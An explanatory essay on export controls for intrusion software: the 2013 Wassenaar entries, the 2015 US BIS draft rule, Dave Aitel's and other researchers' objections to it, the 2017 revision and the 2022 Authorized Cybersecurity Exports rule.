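# Dave Aitel's opposition to export controls on intrusion software, and what it implies for controls on AI models

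## What did the 2013 amendments and the 2015 US proposal set out to control?

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 41 states on which weapons and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military or security uses) to subject to export licensing, added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, proposed a regulation to implement the change. The controls were meant to curb sales of spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers and companies objected that the wording also covered the tools they use to find and fix software flaws. BIS did not go ahead with the proposal, and the United States did not adopt an amended version until 2021.

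Dave Aitel was among the opponents. He had been a computer scientist at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, before founding and leading the security company Immunity. He joined OpenAI in 2024, according to his biography at Lawfare, a website on national security law. Immunity sold software for penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's network, with consent, to find its weak points. Such software relies on exploits, which are code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner does not intend. Sergey Bratus (2015), a Dartmouth College researcher who also opposed the rule, credited companies such as Immunity and Core Security with pioneering the frameworks that automate this work.

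Aitel had money at stake because BIS named penetration-testing products among the items its rule would cover, and Immunity could have needed a license for almost every sale abroad. That is a reason to check his predictions about the rule against other evidence. His employer since 2024 sells AI models, so he also has an interest in how governments control those.

### How a Wassenaar entry becomes law

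The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is voluntary and not a treaty. Its membership has grown to 42 states, including Russia and India but not China or Israel. It has a munitions list and a dual-use list, and any member may propose a change to either, but changes require consensus. The lists cover only transfers, not making, owning or using an item, as Korzak (2025) explains in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*. Each state writes new entries into its own law and decides license applications itself. No member can veto another's exports, unlike under Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, as Maurer and Diamond (2015) note in *Data, Interrupted*.

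A control list entry is a technical description with a code. In 4.D.4, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. An A in place of the D would mean equipment, and an E would mean "technology", which in export control is the know-how needed to develop, produce or use something. A company whose product fits an entry must get a license from its government before sending the product abroad, unless it meets the conditions of a license exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying. The license application describes the item, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. The licensing office can refuse the application or attach conditions to the license.

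The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) points out that the entry does not cover a surveillance tool that doesn't meet its technical criteria, whatever the tool does, although governments can use "catch-all" powers against particular buyers or uses. A harmless product that meets the criteria, however, needs a license. The dispute over intrusion software was therefore largely about wording.

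### The spyware sales behind the entries

Public attention to the trade began in 2009, with reports that Nokia Siemens Networks had supplied interception systems to an Iranian mobile operator. It grew after the Arab Spring of 2011, when journalists and campaigners traced European surveillance technology to Bahrain, Libya and Syria (SIPRI, 2018). The French company Amesys had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government a system called Eagle for monitoring internet traffic. In Bahrain, reporters and privacy groups found evidence that the authorities were using FinFisher against dissidents. FinFisher, sold by the British-German company Gamma International, was a trojan, a program that hides on a device and gives someone else control of it.

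Existing export law covered such products only incidentally. The British government came to require a license for FinFisher, but Export Law Blog reported that it did so because the software used cryptography, which Wassenaar had listed since the 1990s. Whether a spyware maker needed a license therefore depended on a feature that much ordinary software also had.

After critics faulted France and the United Kingdom for letting these exports happen, both governments took proposals to Wassenaar. France proposed controls on network surveillance, following the Amesys affair, and Britain proposed controls on intrusion software. In its July 2015 comment on the US proposal, the British charity Privacy International noted that human rights are not a recognized ground for listing an item at Wassenaar, but judged that they had at least partly motivated both states. In guidance quoted in iTnews' *Infosec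 pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, the British export authority gave as its reason "real concerns about the use of such tools to breach human rights".

### The definition of intrusion software

To count as intrusion software, a program must be "specially designed or modified" to get past a device's defenses, and it can do so in either of two ways. One is to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", which are products that watch what happens on a device, such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The other is to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for keeping code execution safe. The technical notes give three examples:

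- data execution prevention, which stops a processor from running instructions stored in memory meant for data;
- address space layout randomization, which shuffles where the parts of a program sit in memory so that an attacker cannot predict their location;
- sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off area of the system.

Getting past defenses is not sufficient. The program must also do something once it is there. Under clause (a), it extracts data from the device or modifies system or user data. Under clause (b), it modifies "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run. The whole definition has this form:

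(avoids monitoring tools OR defeats countermeasures) AND (takes or alters data OR redirects execution)

Clause (a) describes a hidden program that copies messages off a phone, and clause (b) describes the exploit used to install it. An exploit feeds a program input that makes it run the attacker's instructions instead of its own. The notes exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines), copy-protection software and software that owners install to track or recover their equipment. Mobile phones and smart meters count as devices.

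This definition applies regardless of who uses the software or whether the device's owner has agreed to it. Bratus gave the example of an exploit that makes Windows open its calculator, a common and harmless way to demonstrate a flaw. In his reading, the demonstration is intrusion software because opening the calculator is not part of the vulnerable program's normal execution path. The main limit is the phrase "specially designed", which most countries leave undefined, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

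### Controls one step removed

The 2013 amendments defined intrusion software but placed the controls on related items instead of the software itself. If they had controlled everything that meets the definition, researchers would have needed a license to send an exploit abroad.

| Entry | What needs a license |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
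| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for those same purposes |
| 4.D.1.a | Software for developing or producing the equipment and software above |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using that equipment and software |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

In a commercial spyware system, the trojan on the target's phone is intrusion software and needs no license. Item 4.D.4 covers the program on the police agency's server that builds the trojan, installs it and sends it commands. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described the controlled items as "command and delivery platforms".

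Officials gave Privacy International two reasons for this structure. A control on malware would have hindered researchers and antivirus companies in exchanging samples, and anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might have broken export law. The drafters also relied on exemptions that apply to the whole Wassenaar list. Its General Software Note exempts software that is in the public domain or generally sold to the public, and its General Technology Note exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. British officials believed that almost all penetration-testing software was open source or sold without restriction, and so already exempt. Privacy International understood from them that the entries were not primarily meant to restrict exploits, vulnerability reports, commercial penetration-testing tools or conference talks.

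Entry 4.E.1.c doesn't fit this approach. It skips the intermediate step and controls knowledge of how to write intrusion software, even though the finished exploit can be exported freely. Privacy International gave the example of a researcher who draws up a plan for an exploit that meets the definition of intrusion software and would need a license to send it to a foreign company with no intention of publishing it. Security researchers exchange such explanations all the time, and much of the opposition from Aitel and others arose from this entry and 4.D.4.

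The French proposal became 5.A.1.j, which covers systems that analyze traffic on a carrier-class network such as a national internet backbone, extract and index its content, search it by personal details such as names or email addresses, and map who is in contact with whom. A system needs a license only if it has all of these functions. The entry caused little dispute.

### The BIS proposal of 20 May 2015

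The European Union adopted the new entries in Wassenaar's own words, effective 1 January 2015. The United States moved more slowly. According to Maurer and Diamond, American agencies usually need about six months to turn Wassenaar changes into a final rule. This time they took nearly three times as long and produced only a draft. BIS published it in the Federal Register (2015), the government's official gazette, and invited comments until 20 July.

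The draft would have required a license to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The same rule covered re-exporting them from one foreign country to another or transferring them within one. The draft kept almost no license exceptions. Exporters could still ship to or on behalf of the US government without a license, but they would lose the exceptions for close allies and mass-market software. They would also lose the exception used to export most encryption products, a category that had until then included many penetration-testing tools. BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licenses to certain kinds of customers and destinations.

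BIS would review license applications according to the customer and the product. It promised favorable review for US companies and their subsidiaries outside a list of countries of concern, for established commercial partners in allied states, and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Other applications would get case-by-case review, with human rights among the considerations. But under a "policy of presumptive denial", BIS would normally refuse a license for any product that contained or worked with rootkit or zero-day functions. A rootkit hides deep in an operating system and alters what the system does or reports. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, or an exploit for such a flaw. Applicants would have to explain how their product excluded these functions or state that it had them, and BIS could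 ask for the relevant source code.

The draft also applied the US rule on deemed exports, under which giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it. An American company could therefore have needed a license to let a foreign engineer in its own US office read an unpublished method for building an exploit. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and he expected the rule to cover his work with companies under confidentiality agreements.

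BIS wrote that it did not know what impact the proposed rule would have. It asked companies how many extra license applications they would have to file, how many of those would be for deemed exports, and whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

### Where the draft exceeded Wassenaar

The entries in BIS's draft follow Wassenaar's wording closely. In the draft's introduction, BIS explained that they include penetration-testing products, and that technology for developing intrusion software includes "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that BIS had gone well past what Wassenaar required, and EFF (2015) quoted both statements as additions to the list of controlled technology. This overstates the difference, since the statements explained the entries rather than adding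 to them. They still mattered, because they showed that BIS read Wassenaar's wording as covering products that British officials had expected to stay uncontrolled.

BIS departed most clearly from Wassenaar by withdrawing the mass-market exemption for the new items, in line with its existing treatment of encryption software. Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts software on general sale, and British officials had counted on it to protect commercial penetration-testing tools. The American exemption for published software would still have covered an open-source tool, but not a proprietary product like Immunity's. The presumption against zero-day and rootkit capabilities was also an American addition. The definition of intrusion software uses neither term, and BIS did not define them in the draft. Bratus objected that antivirus products also use rootkit techniques, and that whether an exploit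 is a "zero-day" depends on who already knows about it.

### What BIS tried to clarify

In June 2015 BIS answered its critics in a list of frequently asked questions, much of which Bratus reproduced in his comment. BIS confirmed that exploits, including zero-days, needed no license as such. It also said that the technology entry did not control information about a vulnerability, its causes or how to search for it, but did control unpublished information needed to turn the vulnerability into a controllable exploit that reliably defeats countermeasures. A researcher could take such information to an open conference, or send it to the organizers for presentation there, without a license.

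Other answers from BIS confirmed what companies had feared. BIS offered no exception for deemed exports or for transfers within a company, so an American headquarters would have needed a license to send a penetration-testing tool to its own office abroad. BIS also said that a delivery tool was "presumed to be offensive by design" if it contained a zero-day exploit or was specially programmed to deliver one, even though the exploit on its own could be exported anywhere.

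BIS's answers on reporting flaws were hard to reconcile. It wrote that a researcher could send a working exploit to a software maker without a license, but that information on preparing an exploit for delivery did need one. EFF asked how anyone could submit a working exploit without breaching the second answer. The promise about publication did not resolve this, because researchers report many flaws to the maker in confidence that are never published in full. Asked about a private report to a foreign company, BIS replied that the researcher could send the exploit code freely, but that the accompanying explanation might fall under 4.E.1.c.

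## Why did Aitel argue that the controls would harm security research?

In 2015 Aitel argued that BIS was about to restrict tools and exchanges that defenders depend on, and that the distinctions it was using had no technical meaning. He argued this mostly on Dailydave, a security mailing list hosted by Immunity. By 2018 he was arguing more broadly that export controls are poorly suited to software.

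### The 2015 campaign

On 17 June 2015 BIS officials took questions about the draft on a conference call, which Aitel described the next day in *Why you should fear the new regulations more than you think* (2015). He reported that the officials meant to leave several things uncontrolled, including academic papers bound for publication, exploits that only open a calculator, and free tools such as Metasploit, an open-source framework for running exploits.

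Aitel's main complaint was that BIS would "default deny" every penetration-testing tool on the market, although the payment card industry's security standard and many government rules require such testing. The draft's presumption of denial applied only to products that had or supported rootkit or zero-day functions. But commercial frameworks are modular, so a customer can load any exploit into them, and Aitel concluded that all of them support zero-days. BIS read "support" more narrowly. In an answer that Bratus (2015) reproduced, it gave the example of a tool specially designed or modified to deliver zero-days, and it expected few applications for such products. Immunity would have needed licenses for its foreign sales under either reading, but under Aitel's, BIS would normally have refused them.

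Aitel also mocked BIS for favoring free tools while treating the same tools like plutonium when they were sold. His business interest is most obvious here, because Immunity sold a framework called Canvas. The rule would also have affected Canvas customers. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security, gave Bratus the example of a foreign subsidiary that wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw, using the copy of Canvas that its American parent has bought. The parent would have to wait for a license while attackers exploited the flaw, or run the test from the United States and probably loosen some security controls to let the traffic through.

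Aitel overstated some of his claims. He wrote that the rule did not allow bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, if the findings stayed secret. BIS would have burdened these bounties by requiring a license for some of the information exchanged, but it would not have banned them.

On 20 July, the last day for comments, Aitel asked readers of the list to write to BIS. He told them in *BIS Cyber Regulations* (2015) that one friendly sentence would be enough, and gave them one to use. Volunteers, some of them anonymous, helped him write Immunity's own comments that day in a shared Google document. He thanked them the next day in *An experiment...gone right* (2015) and announced that he would speak about the rule on a panel at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In September, he urged readers in *In Soviet Russia, the Arms Control Agreement Signs You!* (2015) to join the Coalition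 for Responsible Cybersecurity, especially if they had contacts among legislators. BIS later counted almost 300 comments on the draft rule.

Aitel wanted the government to abandon the controls rather than reword them. In *The Crypto Summit and "Just say no"* (21 July 2015), he disagreed with people who assumed that some regulation was inevitable and that the industry should help design the least harmful version. "Export control is a terrible place to PUT regulation over software and ideas," he wrote. He thought companies still resented decades of export controls on encryption, which he believed governments had used to blackmail them. He also thought a broad alliance could make the government drop the idea of regulation.

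### One exploit under the draft rule

Suppose a tester in the United States finds an unknown flaw in a German company's software and writes an exploit to prove it matters. She works on it with a colleague in France and then reports it to the German company. The table applies the draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and the agency's published answers about it to this case.

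| What the tester does | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Finds the flaw and writes the exploit alone | No, because she exports nothing |
| Tells her colleague in France what causes the flaw | No |
| Emails him the exploit code | No |
| Explains to him how to make the exploit beat memory protections reliably | Yes, under 4.E.1.c, unless they mean to publish |
| Gives that explanation to a French engineer in her own US office | Yes, as a deemed export, unless they mean to publish or he has US permanent residence or protected status |
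| Sends her colleague a commercial framework to launch the exploit | Yes, under 4.D.4 |
| Sends the German company the exploit code | No |
| Sends the company, in confidence, an account of how the exploit works | Possibly, under 4.E.1.c |

If the colleague and the company were in Canada, she would not need a license for any of this. In France and Germany, she would need licenses, but BIS might review her applications favorably if it accepted the colleague and the company as established commercial partners.

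BIS sought to require licenses for explanations of an attack but not for its code, on the assumption that researchers could do their work by trading samples. Bratus replied that they also need to exchange explanations of why an attack works and how to find others like it. A software maker that receives only the code has to work out for itself why the attack works, and may issue a patch that stops the demonstrated attack but leaves the underlying weakness. Bratus pointed to public vulnerability records in which a maker first rated a flaw as minor, then had to raise the rating to critical as the researcher supplied more detail.

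Bratus also saw a conflict within the draft. BIS would let researchers share the causes of a flaw, but it presumed denial of license applications for items with zero-day capabilities. He argued that a detailed account of what causes an unreported flaw gives readers the knowledge to exploit it. On his reading, BIS could be least willing to license a tester's most useful report.

Aitel was particularly worried about the exemption for published work. In June he had said that an intention to publish was a very weird thing to rely on if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to investigate, since nobody can prove what they were planning. He returned to the point in *More Wassenaar, Sorry* (2015), posted on 28 December. The finished, free version of Metasploit would be exempt, but anyone writing a new module for it is working on a private copy until release. Aitel thought that if two people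 in different countries write a module together and then decide not to publish it, they are most likely criminally liable. That is probably too strong, because BIS's *FAQs* on its general rules treat research intended for publication as exempt even if no journal ever accepts it, which suggests that the exemption depends on the plan at the time. The plan is still difficult to prove, and more so for a small team that keeps no formal records than for a university.

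### How much the definition covers

Academic researchers made the fullest technical case against the wording seven months before BIS published its draft. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research...*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that the definition describes basic operations of software engineering, which appear in both harmless and malicious programs.

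Their leading example is Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites a program's functions in memory so that other code runs first. Developers use it to debug, monitor and patch software, and malware authors use it too. It modifies the standard execution path of a program, which meets clause (b) of the definition. Their second example is hot-patching, or repairing a program while it runs. The patching tool has to scan memory to find components that address space layout randomization has moved, which in a literal sense defeats the protection.

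In their view, the exemptions help little because they name whole products, while the definition applies to parts. A debugger is exempt, but its component for diverting a program's execution might not be if someone distributed it separately.

Bratus and colleagues also thought that controlling tools one step removed from intrusion software made matters worse. Software engineering advances by automation, as code that programmers once wrote by hand moves into libraries and then into tools that generate it. Their example was automatic exploit generation, in which a program searches other software for bugs and proves that a bug is dangerous by producing a working exploit. Developers can then decide which bugs to fix first. The controls would cover the program that generates the exploits but not the exploits themselves.

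The Detours example is weaker than it looks, because redirecting execution meets only half of the definition and a general-purpose library is hard to describe as specially designed to get past defenses. Automatic exploit generation is a better example because those tools are designed to produce exploits.

Collin Anderson, who studied the entries for the digital rights group Access, gave the phrase "specially designed" much more weight. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, he took it to mean that an item must have properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, so an item that was only incidentally useful for that function would rarely qualify. He checked the entries against the product catalogs of FinFisher and the Italian company Hacking Team and found that they matched the companies' control servers, infection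 devices and operator consoles. He argued that the controls did not cover Metasploit, antivirus products or private research on exploitation, and that an exploit is neither the delivery mechanism nor the administration system that the controls target.

Negotiators similarly assured the legal commentators at Just Security that they had meant to curb products like FinFisher, not exploits or rootkits that researchers use. The charity Privacy International reported in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that BIS had told it much the same about the US draft rules.

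These replies answer the claim that governments intended to control research, but they do less to establish what effect the text would have. The writers at Just Security accepted the negotiators' account but still objected, because they could not see how to separate a rootkit from the tool that installs or communicates with it. Anderson argued that Metasploit was excluded because Wassenaar exempted publicly available software, but the BIS draft did not extend that exemption to paid tools. He himself warned that interpreting the controls to cover standalone exploits would stifle research. Privacy International conceded in its comment to BIS that commercial penetration-testing tools would need licenses, and so would paid training that taught foreigners to write certain exploits.

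### The 2018 essay

Wassenaar had revised part of the wording by May 2018. That month, Aitel published a long essay on his blog, CyberSecPolitics, asking what a good control on software would look like and why 4.D.4 and 5.A.1.j were not good ones.

Aitel began by comparing software with hardware. An inspector can identify a stealth coating by how it was made, and a regulator can restrict antennas above a stated power. He saw no equivalent test for whether a program "bypasses" a protection. Drafters therefore describe what the software can be used for, which makes the entry an end-use control. Officials who apply it end up examining the marketing instead of the code. Such controls also depend on facts that a seller or developer cannot know in advance.

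Anderson and Privacy International had seen much the same difficulty but recommended the opposite. Anderson advised licensing officers to look at a product's advertising, customers and end use as well as its technical specification. Privacy International asked BIS to consider the developer's intent and to add end-use and end-user controls. Anderson had good evidence that spyware sellers know their customers. One contract to install FinFisher's network infection system in Oman included 45 billable days of work such as network analysis, installation and on-site training. Aitel's point is stronger for a general tool that a company sells to many buyers with no further contact.

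Aitel also argued that a control without a performance threshold, a measurable level above which an item needs a license, will reach a huge population that nobody meant to regulate. His example was 5.A.1.j, the entry for internet surveillance systems. He said that its list of functions describes modern breach detection products, which companies use to find intruders on their own networks. These products barely existed when the entry was written, but their parts did, and vendors later combined them. A long list of functions is therefore no substitute for a threshold, especially when free software already provides all those functions.

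Aitel's summary of the entry leaves out two of its limits, the carrier-class network and the search by personal details. Anderson considered relationship mapping a sophisticated function that distinguishes specialized products, and BIS told Privacy International that only five or six systems would need a license. But Privacy International noted that "carrier class" is open to interpretation. Aitel dismissed such phrases as marketing language and argued that nothing in the entry distinguishes a large bank's system from a national internet provider's by speed or storage. A figure for network capacity could narrow the entry, but he warned that performance rises faster in computing than in most manufacturing, so any figure would soon need revising. He thought software controls worked best when tied to an industry standard.

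Aitel conceded that critics were right to correct him for tweeting that export controls "ban" an item. He now compared them to a chronic but fatal disease for a domestic industry. He argued that even a license that is granted automatically, with only a duty to report, is expensive, because small startups now have customers and staff in several countries and must work out which rules apply to them. He gave no figures. In its 2015 draft, BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes, but that covers completing the form and not the cost Aitel had in mind, which was the legal advice a company may need to find out whether it has to apply.

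Aitel also complained that discussions of the cyber controls ignored foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the same or similar technology from countries outside Wassenaar. If they can, a control may only move the business abroad. He wanted governments to establish beforehand whether a control would work, for how long and at what cost, and how they would remove it once it stopped working. Anderson shared part of this concern, citing competition from non-member states as a reason not to control network equipment broadly. The problem was smaller for spyware in 2015, since FinFisher and Hacking Team were based in member states and Israel, though not a member, had adopted the new controls.

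Aitel added that Wassenaar controls are unilateral in practice, because each state interprets them and issues licenses on its own. He cited the American rule on deemed exports, using the example of selling an iPhone to an Iranian in Miami. The example is poor, because BIS describes the rule as covering transfers of controlled technology, not finished goods. But the rule still supports his point, because he could cite it as a concept that exists in one country's controls and not in others'.

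The last part of the essay is the most speculative. Aitel believed that governments had unstated aims, including gathering intelligence from companies' sales reports and gaining leverage over firms that would eventually break such complicated rules. He thought the aim most dangerous to the security industry was control over the sale of zero-days. He argued that the US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws the government has found works only if the government can also restrict the private trade. He cited no document or official statement to support this, and the 2015 draft counts against him because it would have let anyone export a zero-day exploit by itself. The presumption against tools that deliver zero-days fits his suspicion somewhat better.

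In 2015 Aitel had told readers to help force the government to "Just say no". By 2018 he had joined the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC), which advises BIS, the agency that wrote the rules. He wrote that part of his goal was to stop repeating the mistakes made with 5.A.1.j and 4.D.4, by giving such controls a more coherent policy framework.

### Which objections better drafting could meet

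BIS could have fixed several of the problems by itself, by dropping its departures from Wassenaar and writing exceptions for transfers within a company and for foreign colleagues. Privacy International asked for a second draft with explicit protections for research.

The definition and the technology entry were harder to change because they came from Wassenaar's own text. Google (2015) told BIS that only the member states could fix the scope, at their meeting that December. Bratus and colleagues had already proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which sends data off a device without the informed permission of its user or administrator. They reasoned that surveillance requires someone to receive the data. Their proposal would leave most exploits and research tools uncontrolled, but it would still fail the test Aitel set in 2018, because it has no performance threshold and depends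 partly on whether someone gave permission.

Robert Graham, a security researcher who wrote the network scanner masscan, thought no wording of the controls could work. Defenders use masscan to find vulnerable machines and patch them, and attackers use it to find the same machines and break in. Graham argued on his blog, Errata Security (2015), that offensive and defensive tools differ only in who uses them, so a control that keeps software from a repressive government also keeps it from that government's victims. His argument is convincing for scanners and exploits, but much less convincing for a complete spyware system. FinFisher and Hacking Team said they sold only to governments, FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each targeted device, and Anderson could find no legitimate use of their products in strengthening security.

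Aitel's objections about compliance costs, foreign availability and uneven national rules would apply however the control was worded, though a narrower entry would burden fewer companies. These objections apply to antennas and machine tools as much as to software. His claim that software has no measurable property on which to base a control is the one that does not apply to most other goods on the list.

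## What became of the rule, and did the predicted harm occur?

BIS never put its 2015 draft into force. The United States went back to Wassenaar, won narrower wording in December 2017, and adopted it in a rule that took effect in March 2022. Aitel had wanted the government to abandon the controls, but it kept them in a much weaker form than the draft.

### The return to Wassenaar

In January 2016 Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official responsible for export administration, told two House subcommittees that "virtually all" of the comments on the draft had been negative. *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) reports that more than a hundred members of Congress had asked the national security adviser, Susan Rice, to stop the rule. Twelve trade associations also asked for a renegotiation. One was the American Petroleum Institute, so the opposition had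 spread well beyond companies that sell security products.

Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker replied to the associations on 1 March 2016 that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c) and would keep discussing the controls on command and delivery tools. The trade newsletter WTTL (2016) quoted her promise that the administration would not implement any of these controls without first publishing a new proposed rule for comment.

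Every member had to agree to a change, and most had already written the 2013 entries into law. Maurer (2016), in *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*, therefore told the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors human rights, that major revisions were not feasible. The first attempt failed in December 2016, when the American delegation could not persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language, according to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Two months later, the software trade association BSA (2017) and the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity, which Aitel had promoted on his mailing list, urged the new Trump administration to try again. The members agreed on a revision in December 2017.

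### What the 2017 text changed

The list still covers tools for generating or delivering intrusion software, but "command and control" replaced the 2013 wording about operating or communicating with that software. BIS considered the new wording more specific to tools that can be used maliciously. The control can still cover a penetration-testing framework that launches exploits, because the framework delivers them. A new note excludes software that only installs updates with the owner's authorization, unless the update turns the program into intrusion software or a controlled tool.

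The United States tried and failed to have the technology entry 4.E.1.c deleted. But that entry and 4.E.1.a, which covers technology for the controlled tools, no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, to get it resolved. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Governments may still check that anyone relying on these exclusions qualifies.

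Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, called this approach "end-use decontrol". She said in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy* that arms control specialists frown on it because they consider it too easy to get around. It also shares a weakness that Aitel had seen in the exemption for work bound for publication, which is that whether a researcher needs a license depends on her purpose, and she may have to prove it. The exclusion doesn't cover two researchers who compare attack techniques without intending to report a particular flaw.

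The members left the definition of intrusion software alone. Symantec's director of government affairs, Bill Wright, told CyberScoop that the definition's "vast over-breadth" was the basic problem. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) called the disclosure exclusion "a line in the sand", since an exploit may be exempt or controlled depending on the circumstances and on who interprets them. They also pointed out that clause (b), on redirected execution, misses many exploits, because attacks on logical errors in a program often need no outside instructions. Such attacks have probably become more common.

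### The American rule and License Exception ACE

BIS published an interim final rule on 21 October 2021, almost four years after the Wassenaar revision. The rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022, but companies asked for more time to prepare, so BIS moved the date to 7 March in a notice, *Information Security Controls* (2022). It published the final version on 26 May. Despite Pritzker's promise, BIS skipped the proposed-rule stage, as export control law allowed, but it took comments before the rule took effect. It received 12, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The drop suggests the changes had met most of the industry's objections.

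The rule adds the Wassenaar entries to the US control list but allows most exports without a license under a new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Whether an exporter can use ACE depends mainly on the recipient, as the table shows for intrusion tools and the related technology.

| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the tightest US restrictions, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
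| A government body, or someone acting for one, in a wider group of restricted countries that includes China and Russia but also Israel and Taiwan | No, apart from narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident response teams in Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus |
| A private party in a country restricted on national security grounds or under a US arms embargo | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or a US company's subsidiary |
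| Most other recipients | Yes |

Even where the table lists ACE as available, exporters cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization. "Government" includes a telecommunications company in which a state controls at least 25 percent of the voting shares.

ACE also covers most deemed exports, so an American company can usually share controlled technology with foreign engineers in its own offices. The rule has no presumption of denial for zero-day or rootkit functions. Products with controlled encryption functions stay under the encryption entries and keep their own license exception. The 2015 draft would have taken that exception away from penetration-testing tools. In the final version, BIS added the ban on unauthorized use to the encryption exception as well, so that nobody could avoid the ban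 by building cryptography into a hacking tool.

Under the new text, the tester in the earlier example could send the German company her confidential account of the exploit, because doing so counts as vulnerability disclosure. Her explanations to the two French colleagues and the framework she sends abroad would still be controlled, but ACE would let her share them without a license unless she had reason to expect unauthorized use.

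Some complaints remained. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the restriction on people acting for governments would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters, because the company would have to check their affiliations before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the restriction so that governments could not obtain the tools through intermediaries. Others wanted the exclusions to cover the routine exchange of exploits between researchers. BIS replied that much of what they described was already outside the controls, and promised guidance instead of an amendment.

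BIS expected 170 additional license applications a year, costing exporters $2,520 in total, based on 29.6 minutes per application at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but supplied no alternative. Like the 2015 estimate, the BIS figure leaves out the cost of legal advice.

In the preamble to its rule *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that comments on its draft had "revealed serious issues concerning scope and implementation". This strongly supports the critics' complaint about scope, but it is much weaker support for Aitel's broader view that export control is the wrong instrument for software, since BIS kept the controls and expected the narrowed version to have minimal impact.

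Encryption is a partial counterexample to Aitel's claim that software has no measurable property to control. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe how Wassenaar set a threshold in 1998 based on the length of a cipher's key. Despite this threshold, the European Union abolished its controls on encryption traded among its members in 2000, and the United States then relaxed its own for those countries and other allies.

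### Evidence of harm to research

BIS never applied its draft, so nobody could observe the harm that Aitel and others predicted from it. The closest available test is what happened in places that adopted the 2013 Wassenaar text, such as the European Union and Japan. The test is imperfect because the American draft was stricter.

The best-documented case is Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new exploits. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored the contest and passed the flaws to the affected companies. Before the March 2015 event in Vancouver, the organizers warned entrants that exploits were "export controlled items" and told them to consult lawyers, according to an email described in Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. Three months later, BIS said its draft rule would not require a license for exploits themselves.

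HP then withdrew from the mobile edition of the contest, planned for Tokyo that November. In a statement, it blamed the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in Wassenaar countries (quoted in SC Media, *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*). HP needed to pass each finding quickly from the researcher to its own staff and then to the maker of the phone or software. The organizer, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the changes (Goodin 2015, *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*). If Ruiu was right, HP alone spent about 400 times BIS's later estimate of the yearly paperwork cost for all exporters.

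Ruiu made the announcement on Aitel's mailing list. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (2015), he called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording and blamed Japan's version of the controls. He planned to hold a smaller contest anyway and to give the flaws directly to companies' representatives in Japan, so that nothing would have to cross a border first.

The damage did not last. The Zero Day Initiative, by then part of Trend Micro, returned to Tokyo in October 2016 and paid out $215,000, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). It offered more than $500,000 for the next contest, which Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* for 1 and 2 November. Both dates fell before the Wassenaar revision, so such a contest was still possible under the 2013 text, although legal uncertainty had driven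 off a large sponsor for a year. That supports Aitel's argument about compliance costs more than it supports predictions that the controls would shut research down.

Other claims of harm have less evidence. Moussouris told CyberScoop that uncertainty had led researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States, where no control was in force. This is plausible, but she named no case, and such cases are hard to document because people rarely announce what they have decided not to share. She also said that a white paper describing an intrusion technique would have needed a license, but that was true only of papers not intended for publication.

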